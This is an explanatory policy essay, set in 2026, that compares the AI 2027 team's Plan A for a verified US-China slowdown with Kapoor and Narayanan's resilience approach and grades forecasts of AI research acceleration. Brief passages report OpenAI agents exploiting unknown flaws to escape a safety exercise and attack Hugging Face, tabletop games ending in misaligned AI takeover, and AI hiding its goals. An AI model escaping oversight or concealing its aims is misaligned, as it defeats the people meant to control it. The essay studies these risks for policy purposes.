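Neither government would have to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, outlines the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and Kokotajlo added details in interviews:

1. **Control new chips.** Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, at about 90 per cent. Auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips went only to approved data centres.
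2. **Find the existing chips.** Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The authors think they could trace 98.5 per cent.
3. **Separate research from customer service.** Data centres that answer customers' questions would have slow connections between their chips, which makes them very inefficient for training. Customers' conversations would stay as private as they are now.
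4. **Publish the research.** Auditors from several countries would make sure that the training data centres logged and published everything they did, so rival companies and academics could spot a dangerous experiment as it happened.

Some of this could begin at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and Alexander thinks the equipment for that would take another year or two to develop. The team expects the first hardware to cost several billion dollars, and later equipment to add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

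Smuggling could ruin the deal even if both governments were honest. China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, in which case it couldn't prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo therefore favours either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

The last safeguard is called *mutually assured compute destruction*. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. As a cruder precaution, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Either country could then seize its rival's data centres without firing missiles at the rival's territory.

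Plan A assumes that superintelligence is close, that progress towards it requires enormous numbers of chips, and that a decade is long enough to make it safe. It also needs two governments to want a deal at the same time. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders don't yet take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to become interested in a deal if they realise that they can't catch up. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

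### The case against extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering Thompson, who had accepted their economic argument but not their reassurance about AI's dangers. They took him to support extraordinary rules. He had not said exactly what those rules would be, so they defined them as rules that would stop companies from selling products the government considered too dangerous.

They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown that harm will follow, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. They do not consider a voluntary test before release very extraordinary, and think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on chips "modest". The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic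 models that June appears to have all three features, since officials acted on fears of misuse, placed the burden on the company, and used export controls to do so.

A comparison with nuclear weapons is central to Kapoor and Narayanan's case. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It works to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". To keep an ability away from criminals for longer than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. They challenge supporters of such rules to say how far the restrictions should go.

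Kapoor and Narayanan also point to controls that the United States abandoned. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a counterexample, which is that terrorism with dynamite led the public to accept much more government surveillance.

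For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years these tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms were new, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

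They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which can't afford it, and to reward people who report flaws. They had already proposed screening orders for dangerous materials, and they also want trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that officials can find the gaps.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to build resilience. It needs new laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American government has become bad at all three. Even the measures that both sides endorsed in 2025 had led to no concrete federal action. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can do it alone. They warn that governments that keep neglecting resilience may be forced into the extraordinary measures anyway.

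### Which conflicts are real

| Measure | Plan A | Kapoor and Narayanan | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of releases | National regulators decide what companies may train and release | Oppose licences but accept short tests before release | One of degree over tests, real over a lasting power to refuse |
| Limits on open weights | Companies publish their methods but keep advanced models in guarded data centres | Oppose limits | Real for the most advanced models |
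| International slowdown | The core of the plan | Expect any such controls to erode and become more intrusive | Real |
| Public defence spending | A small part of the plan | The first priority | One of degree |

The dispute over open weights has narrowed. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, but Plan A would make companies share their methods so that dozens of others could compete. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, liked this feature but disagreed with other parts of the plan. Some of the dispute remains because a model kept in a guarded building cannot also be available for the public to download.

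Kapoor and Narayanan say AI lacks a bottleneck. Chips could be one, but only for training new models, which takes a data centre that inspectors can find. Someone who downloads a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it.

The short lead of the best models is likewise a stronger argument against withholding a finished model than against slowing research. Followers are only months behind partly because they copy the leaders, so they would probably slow down too if the leaders did. Kokotajlo thinks the most effective way to slow China would be to slow the United States. He suggests making American companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

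Both sides expect controls to weaken as training gets cheaper. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no verified deal is possible. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. Kapoor and Narayanan think a single technical breakthrough could undo the controls much sooner.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would oppose Plan A if he were sure that AI is a normal technology and lean towards it if he expected superintelligence by 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have passed earlier warning signs almost without noticing. IFP, a Washington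 think tank, more modestly wants to keep a slowdown possible by having the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either government has decided to slow down.

### Whether a slowdown would hold

Tom Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A, makes the best technical criticism of it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, companies could race to superintelligence with far more computing power than they had at the start.

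The size of this danger depends on how much research speeds up when researchers have more chips. If ten times as many chips make research *k* times faster, then with *c* times as many chips

time to superintelligence = original time ÷ *k*^(log₁₀ *c*)

Davidson takes a *k* of about 5 from the AI Futures Project, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare it was something like 3. The table applies both figures to a race that would have taken one year when the deal began.

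| Chips available, compared with the start | Time if *k* = 5 | Time if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent, in a hidden project | 19 years | 7 years |
| 100 times as many, after a collapse in 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 10,000 times as many, after a collapse in 2040 | 14 hours | 4½ days |

These figures extrapolate far from a rough guess, but they show an uncomfortable trade-off. If research depends more on chips, a hidden project is less of a threat but a collapse is more dangerous. A hidden project could also move faster than the table shows, because it could use everyone else's published research.

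Plan A calls for destroying a cheater's compute, but Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. The United States doesn't launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would strike back. The same fear could stop it from destroying China's data centres, even after China had cheated. By the 2030s, the targets would include robots and chip factories that make up most of the economy. Detection would also have to be very fast, since even a few days could be too long.

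Kokotajlo replied on 80,000 Hours that the loss should be enormous, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. He thinks a government that expected a rival's AI to disempower it would still act, and that if it held back because the danger seemed small, the world would at least have had several more years of safety research. The reply is only partly convincing, because a government could underestimate the danger. Kokotajlo's own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will mistakenly approve a dangerous AI. He called Davidson's alternative, which bans new data centres and lets software improve slowly, "very reasonable".

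The team has also tested the plan in about ten tabletop exercises that began with the two countries already interested in a deal. These went much better on average than the team's other exercises. But in roughly two of them, the countries limited computing power without making research public. The countries learned little about safety, a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Such exercises can expose a weakness in a plan, but the organisers' assumptions shape what players can do, so a good result is weak evidence that the plan would work.

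Other critics object to what verification would require, even if it worked. The author Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against searches. Zvi answers that limits on computing power are not totalitarianism and that Naam compares the plan with a future in which nothing goes badly wrong. But if superintelligence is not coming, Naam's comparison is the right one, and Zvi agrees that Plan A would then be a very large mistake.

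Kokotajlo has conceded more to Richard Ngo than to any other critic. Ngo criticised the plan for giving too much weight to the race with China and too little to domestic politics. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with American regulation, which he considers more realistic and more likely to persuade China. He has also suggested a law that would let the government stop an intelligence explosion, with Congress or the Supreme Court overseeing the president. Such a law would remove one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three objections because it would go through the normal process, but it would still restrict companies before any harm had occurred.

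### Whether resilience can answer a loss of control

The strongest objection to Kapoor and Narayanan's programme is that their reply to Thompson covers criminals and hostile states but not an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. Many of the same defences would still help. A hospital with secure software is harder for an escaped AI to attack, and a laboratory that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one, whoever places it.

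However, the fuzzer is a poor guide here because it reports a flaw and leaves a person to decide what to do next. OpenAI's agents decided for themselves when they used previously unknown flaws to escape a safety exercise and attack Hugging Face. And if an AI hid its goals, as Kokotajlo fears, there would be no visible failures to use in improving defences before the failure that mattered most.

Zvi makes a similar point about Buterin's list of defences, which includes secure hardware and protection against pandemics. He thinks they are worth building in any case but would not be enough against a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would repeat their earlier argument that people should never give an AI so much power. That argument works for AI that a hospital or bank chooses to install, but it is weaker for a model that gains access by breaking in.

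A government could invest in resilience and also monitor the laboratories more closely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one such proposal, which OpenAI published in June. It calls for a national resilience strategy covering computing power, biological defence and cybersecurity, and for a stronger federal testing centre that would also measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also wants federal law to adopt the main state rules and then override the states. The testing centre could warn officials that ordinary defences were about to become inadequate, but officials would still need the power to act.

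### How officials received Plan A

No official appears to have publicly responded to Plan A by December 2026. Axios' report on the launch quoted no reaction from anyone in government. Kokotajlo seemed to expect this, and told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". The authors consulted policymakers, whom they do not name, while writing, so some had seen the ideas before publication, but this does not show that any of them supported the plan.

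The press was interested but sceptical. A columnist at Semafor liked the plan's enthusiasm for economic growth but thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders. Kokotajlo answered that the team had aimed for careful analysis and hoped savvier people would make it persuasive.

The proposals in Congress that summer more closely resembled other plans. Semafor reported that Bernie Sanders was preparing his ban on superintelligence, which is closer to Plan S. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted the government to certify new models, a form of the licensing that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. Both proposals followed security incidents involving AI, which are more likely to have prompted them than a scenario that recommends different policies.

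Kokotajlo found the AI companies' response the most encouraging. About 1,000 employees signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate a slowdown with other countries, and he told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had called this reasonable. By early August he had raised his estimate of Plan A's chances from 15 to 18 per cent. Plan A goes much further than the petition, which would not require the government to use its power to slow AI down.

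## What events since April 2025 say about each account

By December 2026, officials weighing Plan A against resilience had 20 months of evidence that neither team had when it wrote its first account. In that time, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, while the wider economy changed little. Both accounts allow for that combination, so these events are only limited evidence of which is right.

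### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
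| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leader's head start on its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives 0.75, but seven of them concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate the result. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

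The whole plot of AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that speed-up was well behind the scenario's schedule. AI 2027 assumed that AI was already helping researchers noticeably in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. As a result, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. It estimated that the speed-up had grown by the end of the year to about the level it had originally assumed for the start.

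At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and takeoff become about 32, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 0.75, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it between 0.7 and 0.9.

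### Dates that moved later, then earlier

When AI 2027 was published, its team's median forecasts for AGI were 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland). The team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The later updates use narrower milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is one that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

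| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's coding had improved faster than they expected. One new model impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of what an automated coder must handle from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. The change in November was much larger. Lifland now expected a superhuman researcher more than two years before the date he had given in August for an automated coder, a less advanced system.

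Most of that change came from one report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

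Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, roughly 80 per cent of a doubling (2^0.8). They estimated that this put AI's help with research five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been less than 4 per cent. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

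Their various extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic and its staff reported about themselves.

Other people drew similar conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculated that if the acceleration compounded, superintelligence would, by naive extrapolation, arrive within a year. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over in as little as six to twelve months.

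### Doubts about the speed-up

The blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that Anthropic had probably given its researchers many more chips for experiments, as any sensible company would if AI made them more productive. If the supply of chips grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times faster.

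Tadepalli also distrusted Anthropic staff's reports, in informal polls, that they worked up to 12 times faster with AI. He worked out that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40 per cent of their colleagues or 30 per cent of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times in their work and only 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress.

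The figure from the OpenAI question is probably too low, because it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be larger. But if his two factors multiply, more chips and the OpenAI figure together explain progress about 1.4 times faster. METR measured a rate of 1.9 for Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but the rate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Something unusual may have happened at Anthropic, or its earlier scores may have understated what its models could do.

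### Predictions of the normal technology account

"AI as Normal Technology" contains few dates, so it is harder to grade. Its most testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

On ForecastBench, a running contest from the Forecasting Research Institute, the best human forecasters still beat the best model in October 2025. The trend suggested that AI would match them around November 2026. A tie would not refute the prediction, but continued improvement at that rate soon would. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that the model usually beat people in short online debates when it was given a few personal details about its opponent. However, the human debaters had no special training, and participants had nothing to lose by changing a stated opinion.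 The models in both tests were old by late 2026, so the results may well understate what AI can now do.

The evidence on whether adoption is slow is mixed. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue by 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which is an annual rate of $68 billion. Revenue that high means customers are using the product regularly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how long firms take to reorganise around AI, which revenue doesn't measure.

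The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

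These results count against anyone who expected AI's abilities to level off, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect. The results are a bigger problem for officials who treat slow progress as the safe assumption. They also suggest that AI 2027's dates, though slightly early, were closer than most people's, which were too late.

### The mathematics of 2026

The joint statement's clearest failure is its expectation that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029. Mathematics overtook it more than two years early:

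- In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.
- In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how quickly the number of steps grows when a computer multiplies ever larger grids of numbers. Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected a different answer.
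- In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), a computer has checked the main proof.

Someone defending the statement could argue that mathematics isn't science, but this is weak because the signatories gave no sign of wanting to exclude mathematics. A stronger defence is that a model is not independent if people choose its problems. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that set records with a technique a mathematician had pioneered in 2006. In the October paper, however, the model itself made the discovery, which the signatories had thought AI would be unable to do.

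The AI 2027 side was too cautious. The results support its view that AI could soon reach expert level in research, but they don't show that AI can improve itself quickly. A proof checker can verify an argument within moments, whereas testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks and thousands of chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more to explain, because they did not predict the rapid progress in mathematics. It is compatible with their theory, since they argue that the main limits on AI lie in the outside world, and mathematics has hardly any such limits. But they had also argued that few important tasks are like chess, where a person adds almost nothing to the machine. Research mathematics is now closer to chess than they expected, although Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved on the model's proof. To defend their theory, Narayanan and Kapoor now have to explain why AI research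 is more like medicine than like mathematics.

### Fast research in an ordinary economy

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74). For research to be 1.7 times faster, AI would also have to help a great deal with the work that people still lead.

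In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and said people still set the company's research priorities. Two months later, OpenAI published weaker results. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks in one area, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These results don't contradict the announcement, because a system that sometimes finishes a task of a few days may still fail many shorter ones.

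The national figures for the United States look much more ordinary. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent that quarter, partly because companies were investing in AI, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). That investment does not measure how much anyone gains from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

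The evidence on jobs is less clear. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the quarter. International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI displacing workers could explain this, but profits can grow faster than wages for other reasons. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent that autumn, according to Business Standard (October 2026), but this is better evidence of students' fears than of what employers have done.

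Both accounts are consistent with this combination. In AI 2027's scenario, the economy hardly changes until 2028, while "AI as Normal Technology" argues that firms need years to adapt. Suppose a year like 2026 was 60 per cent likely if AI 2027 is right and 70 per cent likely if "AI as Normal Technology" is right. An official who began by thinking the two equally likely should then lower the probability of AI 2027 only slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent.

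In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that today's models are much less productive than they look because they lack basic ways of learning. If he is right, ordinary productivity figures are poor evidence against a takeoff, because they would improve only once models overcame that weakness.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

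Ramez Naam, who criticised Plan A, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, the extra gains add up to only a quarter of the original. Feedback five times stronger would make each improvement as large as the last, so the gains would continue indefinitely.

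Naam argues that new ideas get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more chips and people to keep up the pace. He also thinks test scores exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He argued too that progress showed no sign of speeding up, but METR's report appeared less than six weeks later and, if it is right, that argument has failed. His other arguments may still hold, because research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, as other AI forecasters had been, and called for better data.

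Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that better software, without more chips or outside data, would cause an explosion in AI capabilities within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. He also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. For that year, Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game and fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

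Erdil is a sceptic only by comparison with Kokotajlo. Someone who gives an explosion a 20 per cent chance would move to 50 per cent after seeing evidence four times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't, and someone who starts at 10 per cent would need evidence nine times as likely. One good measurement could provide evidence that strong. Both men thought society needed a serious plan in either case, though Erdil considered it too early to pause. Both are far from Narayanan and Kapoor, who think in terms of half a century or more.

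### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), separates three claims that much of the debate treats as one: that AI will soon automate its own research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. The news of 2026 is mostly evidence for the first claim. Tadepalli makes the same point about METR's report, since people who expect slow progress usually think the obstacles come after AI research is automated.

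For 2026, the AI Futures Project planned to track revenue, company valuations, studies of how much AI helps researchers, and the length of coding tasks AI can complete. These measures show whether events are keeping pace with AI 2027, but high revenue and long coding tasks would not count against "AI as Normal Technology". The indicators below are more useful for comparing the two accounts because each account implies a different result.

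| Indicator | If a takeoff is coming | If AI stays normal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress from a fixed number of chips | Speeds up with each new model | Speeds up once, then levels off | One disputed estimate from one company |
| Weak research judgement | Disappears within a few models | Persists while coding improves | Agents still fail many research tasks |
| The leading company's advantage | Grows as its AI does more research | Rivals keep catching up | Google has closed much of the public gap |
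| Skill in fields with slow feedback, such as medicine | Improves without many new trials | Waits for trials and everyday use | Little evidence either way |
| Productivity of firms that use AI heavily | Jumps with little reorganisation | Rises after years of reorganisation | No clear jump in national figures |

The first indicator would address the points raised by both Naam and Tadepalli, but companies would have to disclose how many chips they use for experiments. In a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), OpenAI began publishing figures on its agents' workload, the number of experiments its researchers run, and its models' test scores. METR's assessment went into more depth, but Anthropic decided what the public could see.

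The leading company's advantage is easier to observe. Google's models had been well behind, and Tadepalli takes their return to the front as a sign that AI's help with research is not yet decisive. But this argument has the same weakness as Sacks's in 2025, because the companies' internal models might be much further apart than their public ones.

The fourth indicator most directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that outside limits slow AI's effects. That claim would be seriously weakened if a model trained mostly on code and mathematics began to make reliable medical discoveries with few new trials. If AI research became fully automated and medical results still took years, the AI 2027 team would have to explain the delay.

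As of December 2026, the two sides do not appear to have published the shared metrics they promised in their joint statement in Asterisk. The nearest substitutes are the CRUX experiments and a yearly forecasting survey that the AI Futures Project worked on with two other groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". In neither project have both sides agreed in advance on a result that would change their minds.

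## Policies that hold up whichever account is right

Since no agreed test is likely to settle the dispute soon, officials have to choose policies without knowing which account is right. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whose work FAS cites, advises them to state their predictions openly and to prepare for those predictions to fail. A *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well under each account even if it is the best under neither, would meet that standard. But the several ways to compare policies don't always favour the same one.

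### Three ways to choose

A government preparing for both accounts could limit the training of powerful models now, spend only on resilience, or combine transparency and resilience with *triggers*, conditions that bring limits into force once AI meets them. The losses below are invented, and a higher number is worse.

| Policy | Loss in a fast takeoff | Loss if AI stays normal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
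| Strict limits now | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Resilience alone | 100 | 5 | 80 |
| Transparency and resilience with triggers | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Regret is a policy's loss minus the loss of the best policy for the same world. In a fast takeoff, the best policy is strict limits, with a loss of 20, so resilience alone, with a loss of 100, has a regret of 80.

One method is to choose the policy with the lowest *expected loss*, which weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, then

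expected loss = *p* × loss in a takeoff + (1 − *p*) × loss if AI stays normal

The expected loss is 30 − 10*p* for strict limits, 5 + 95*p* for resilience alone and 10 + 30*p* for the trigger policy. The trigger policy has the lowest when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.5, so two ministers who put the chance of a takeoff at 10 and 45 per cent could vote for the same bill.

*Minimax regret* doesn't require probabilities. It means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again the trigger policy, at 20. A minister who looked only at the largest possible loss would choose strict limits, because the loss under them never exceeds 30.

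A third approach is to keep options open, which is useful only if officials will get evidence about which account is right before they have to commit. If *p* is 0.3, the trigger policy has an expected loss of 19. Knowing which account was right before choosing a policy would halve the expected loss to 9.5.

The trigger policy depends heavily on timing. If the triggers fire late and its loss in a takeoff is 70, its largest regret rises to 50 and strict limits become the better choice. They are better whenever that loss exceeds 45. The policy's loss in a normal world could triple to 30 before strict limits were equally good. A government with these losses should therefore worry much more about slow triggers than about overspending on preparation.

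Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody wants can change the result, so whoever draws up the list of options has a good deal of influence over the choice. Suppose someone proposes shutting down AI development, with a loss of 0 in a takeoff and 60 if AI stays normal. The government rejects the idea because its largest regret is 55. But the best possible loss in a takeoff is now 0, which raises the trigger policy's largest regret to 40, so the government chooses strict limits, whose largest regret is 25.

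Whether a policy holds up also depends on which possible worlds it is tested against. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose a commitment on safety research. Its main calculations assume a takeoff lasting 18 or 36 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A commitment that minimises the maximum regret across such worlds could be a poor choice if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

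The robust option is not always the moderate one. In the climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), the policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated emissions nearly thirty years before one of the alternatives. Minimising average regret gave the same date, so the result was not only due to focusing on the worst case.

### Whether to use probabilities at all

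Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to base policy on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that a single probability can mislead, but he would keep asking experts for one and also ask about the evidence behind it.

Lohn uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, so what Lohn calls the *Belief* in a star is one in six. All three hidden faces might also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is four in six. The gap between the two figures represents ignorance, which Lohn thinks is the main kind of uncertainty about AI catastrophes.

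He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Nobody asked the groups how strong they thought the evidence was. Lohn shows that they could, in principle, have agreed completely about the evidence for a catastrophe:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
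| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

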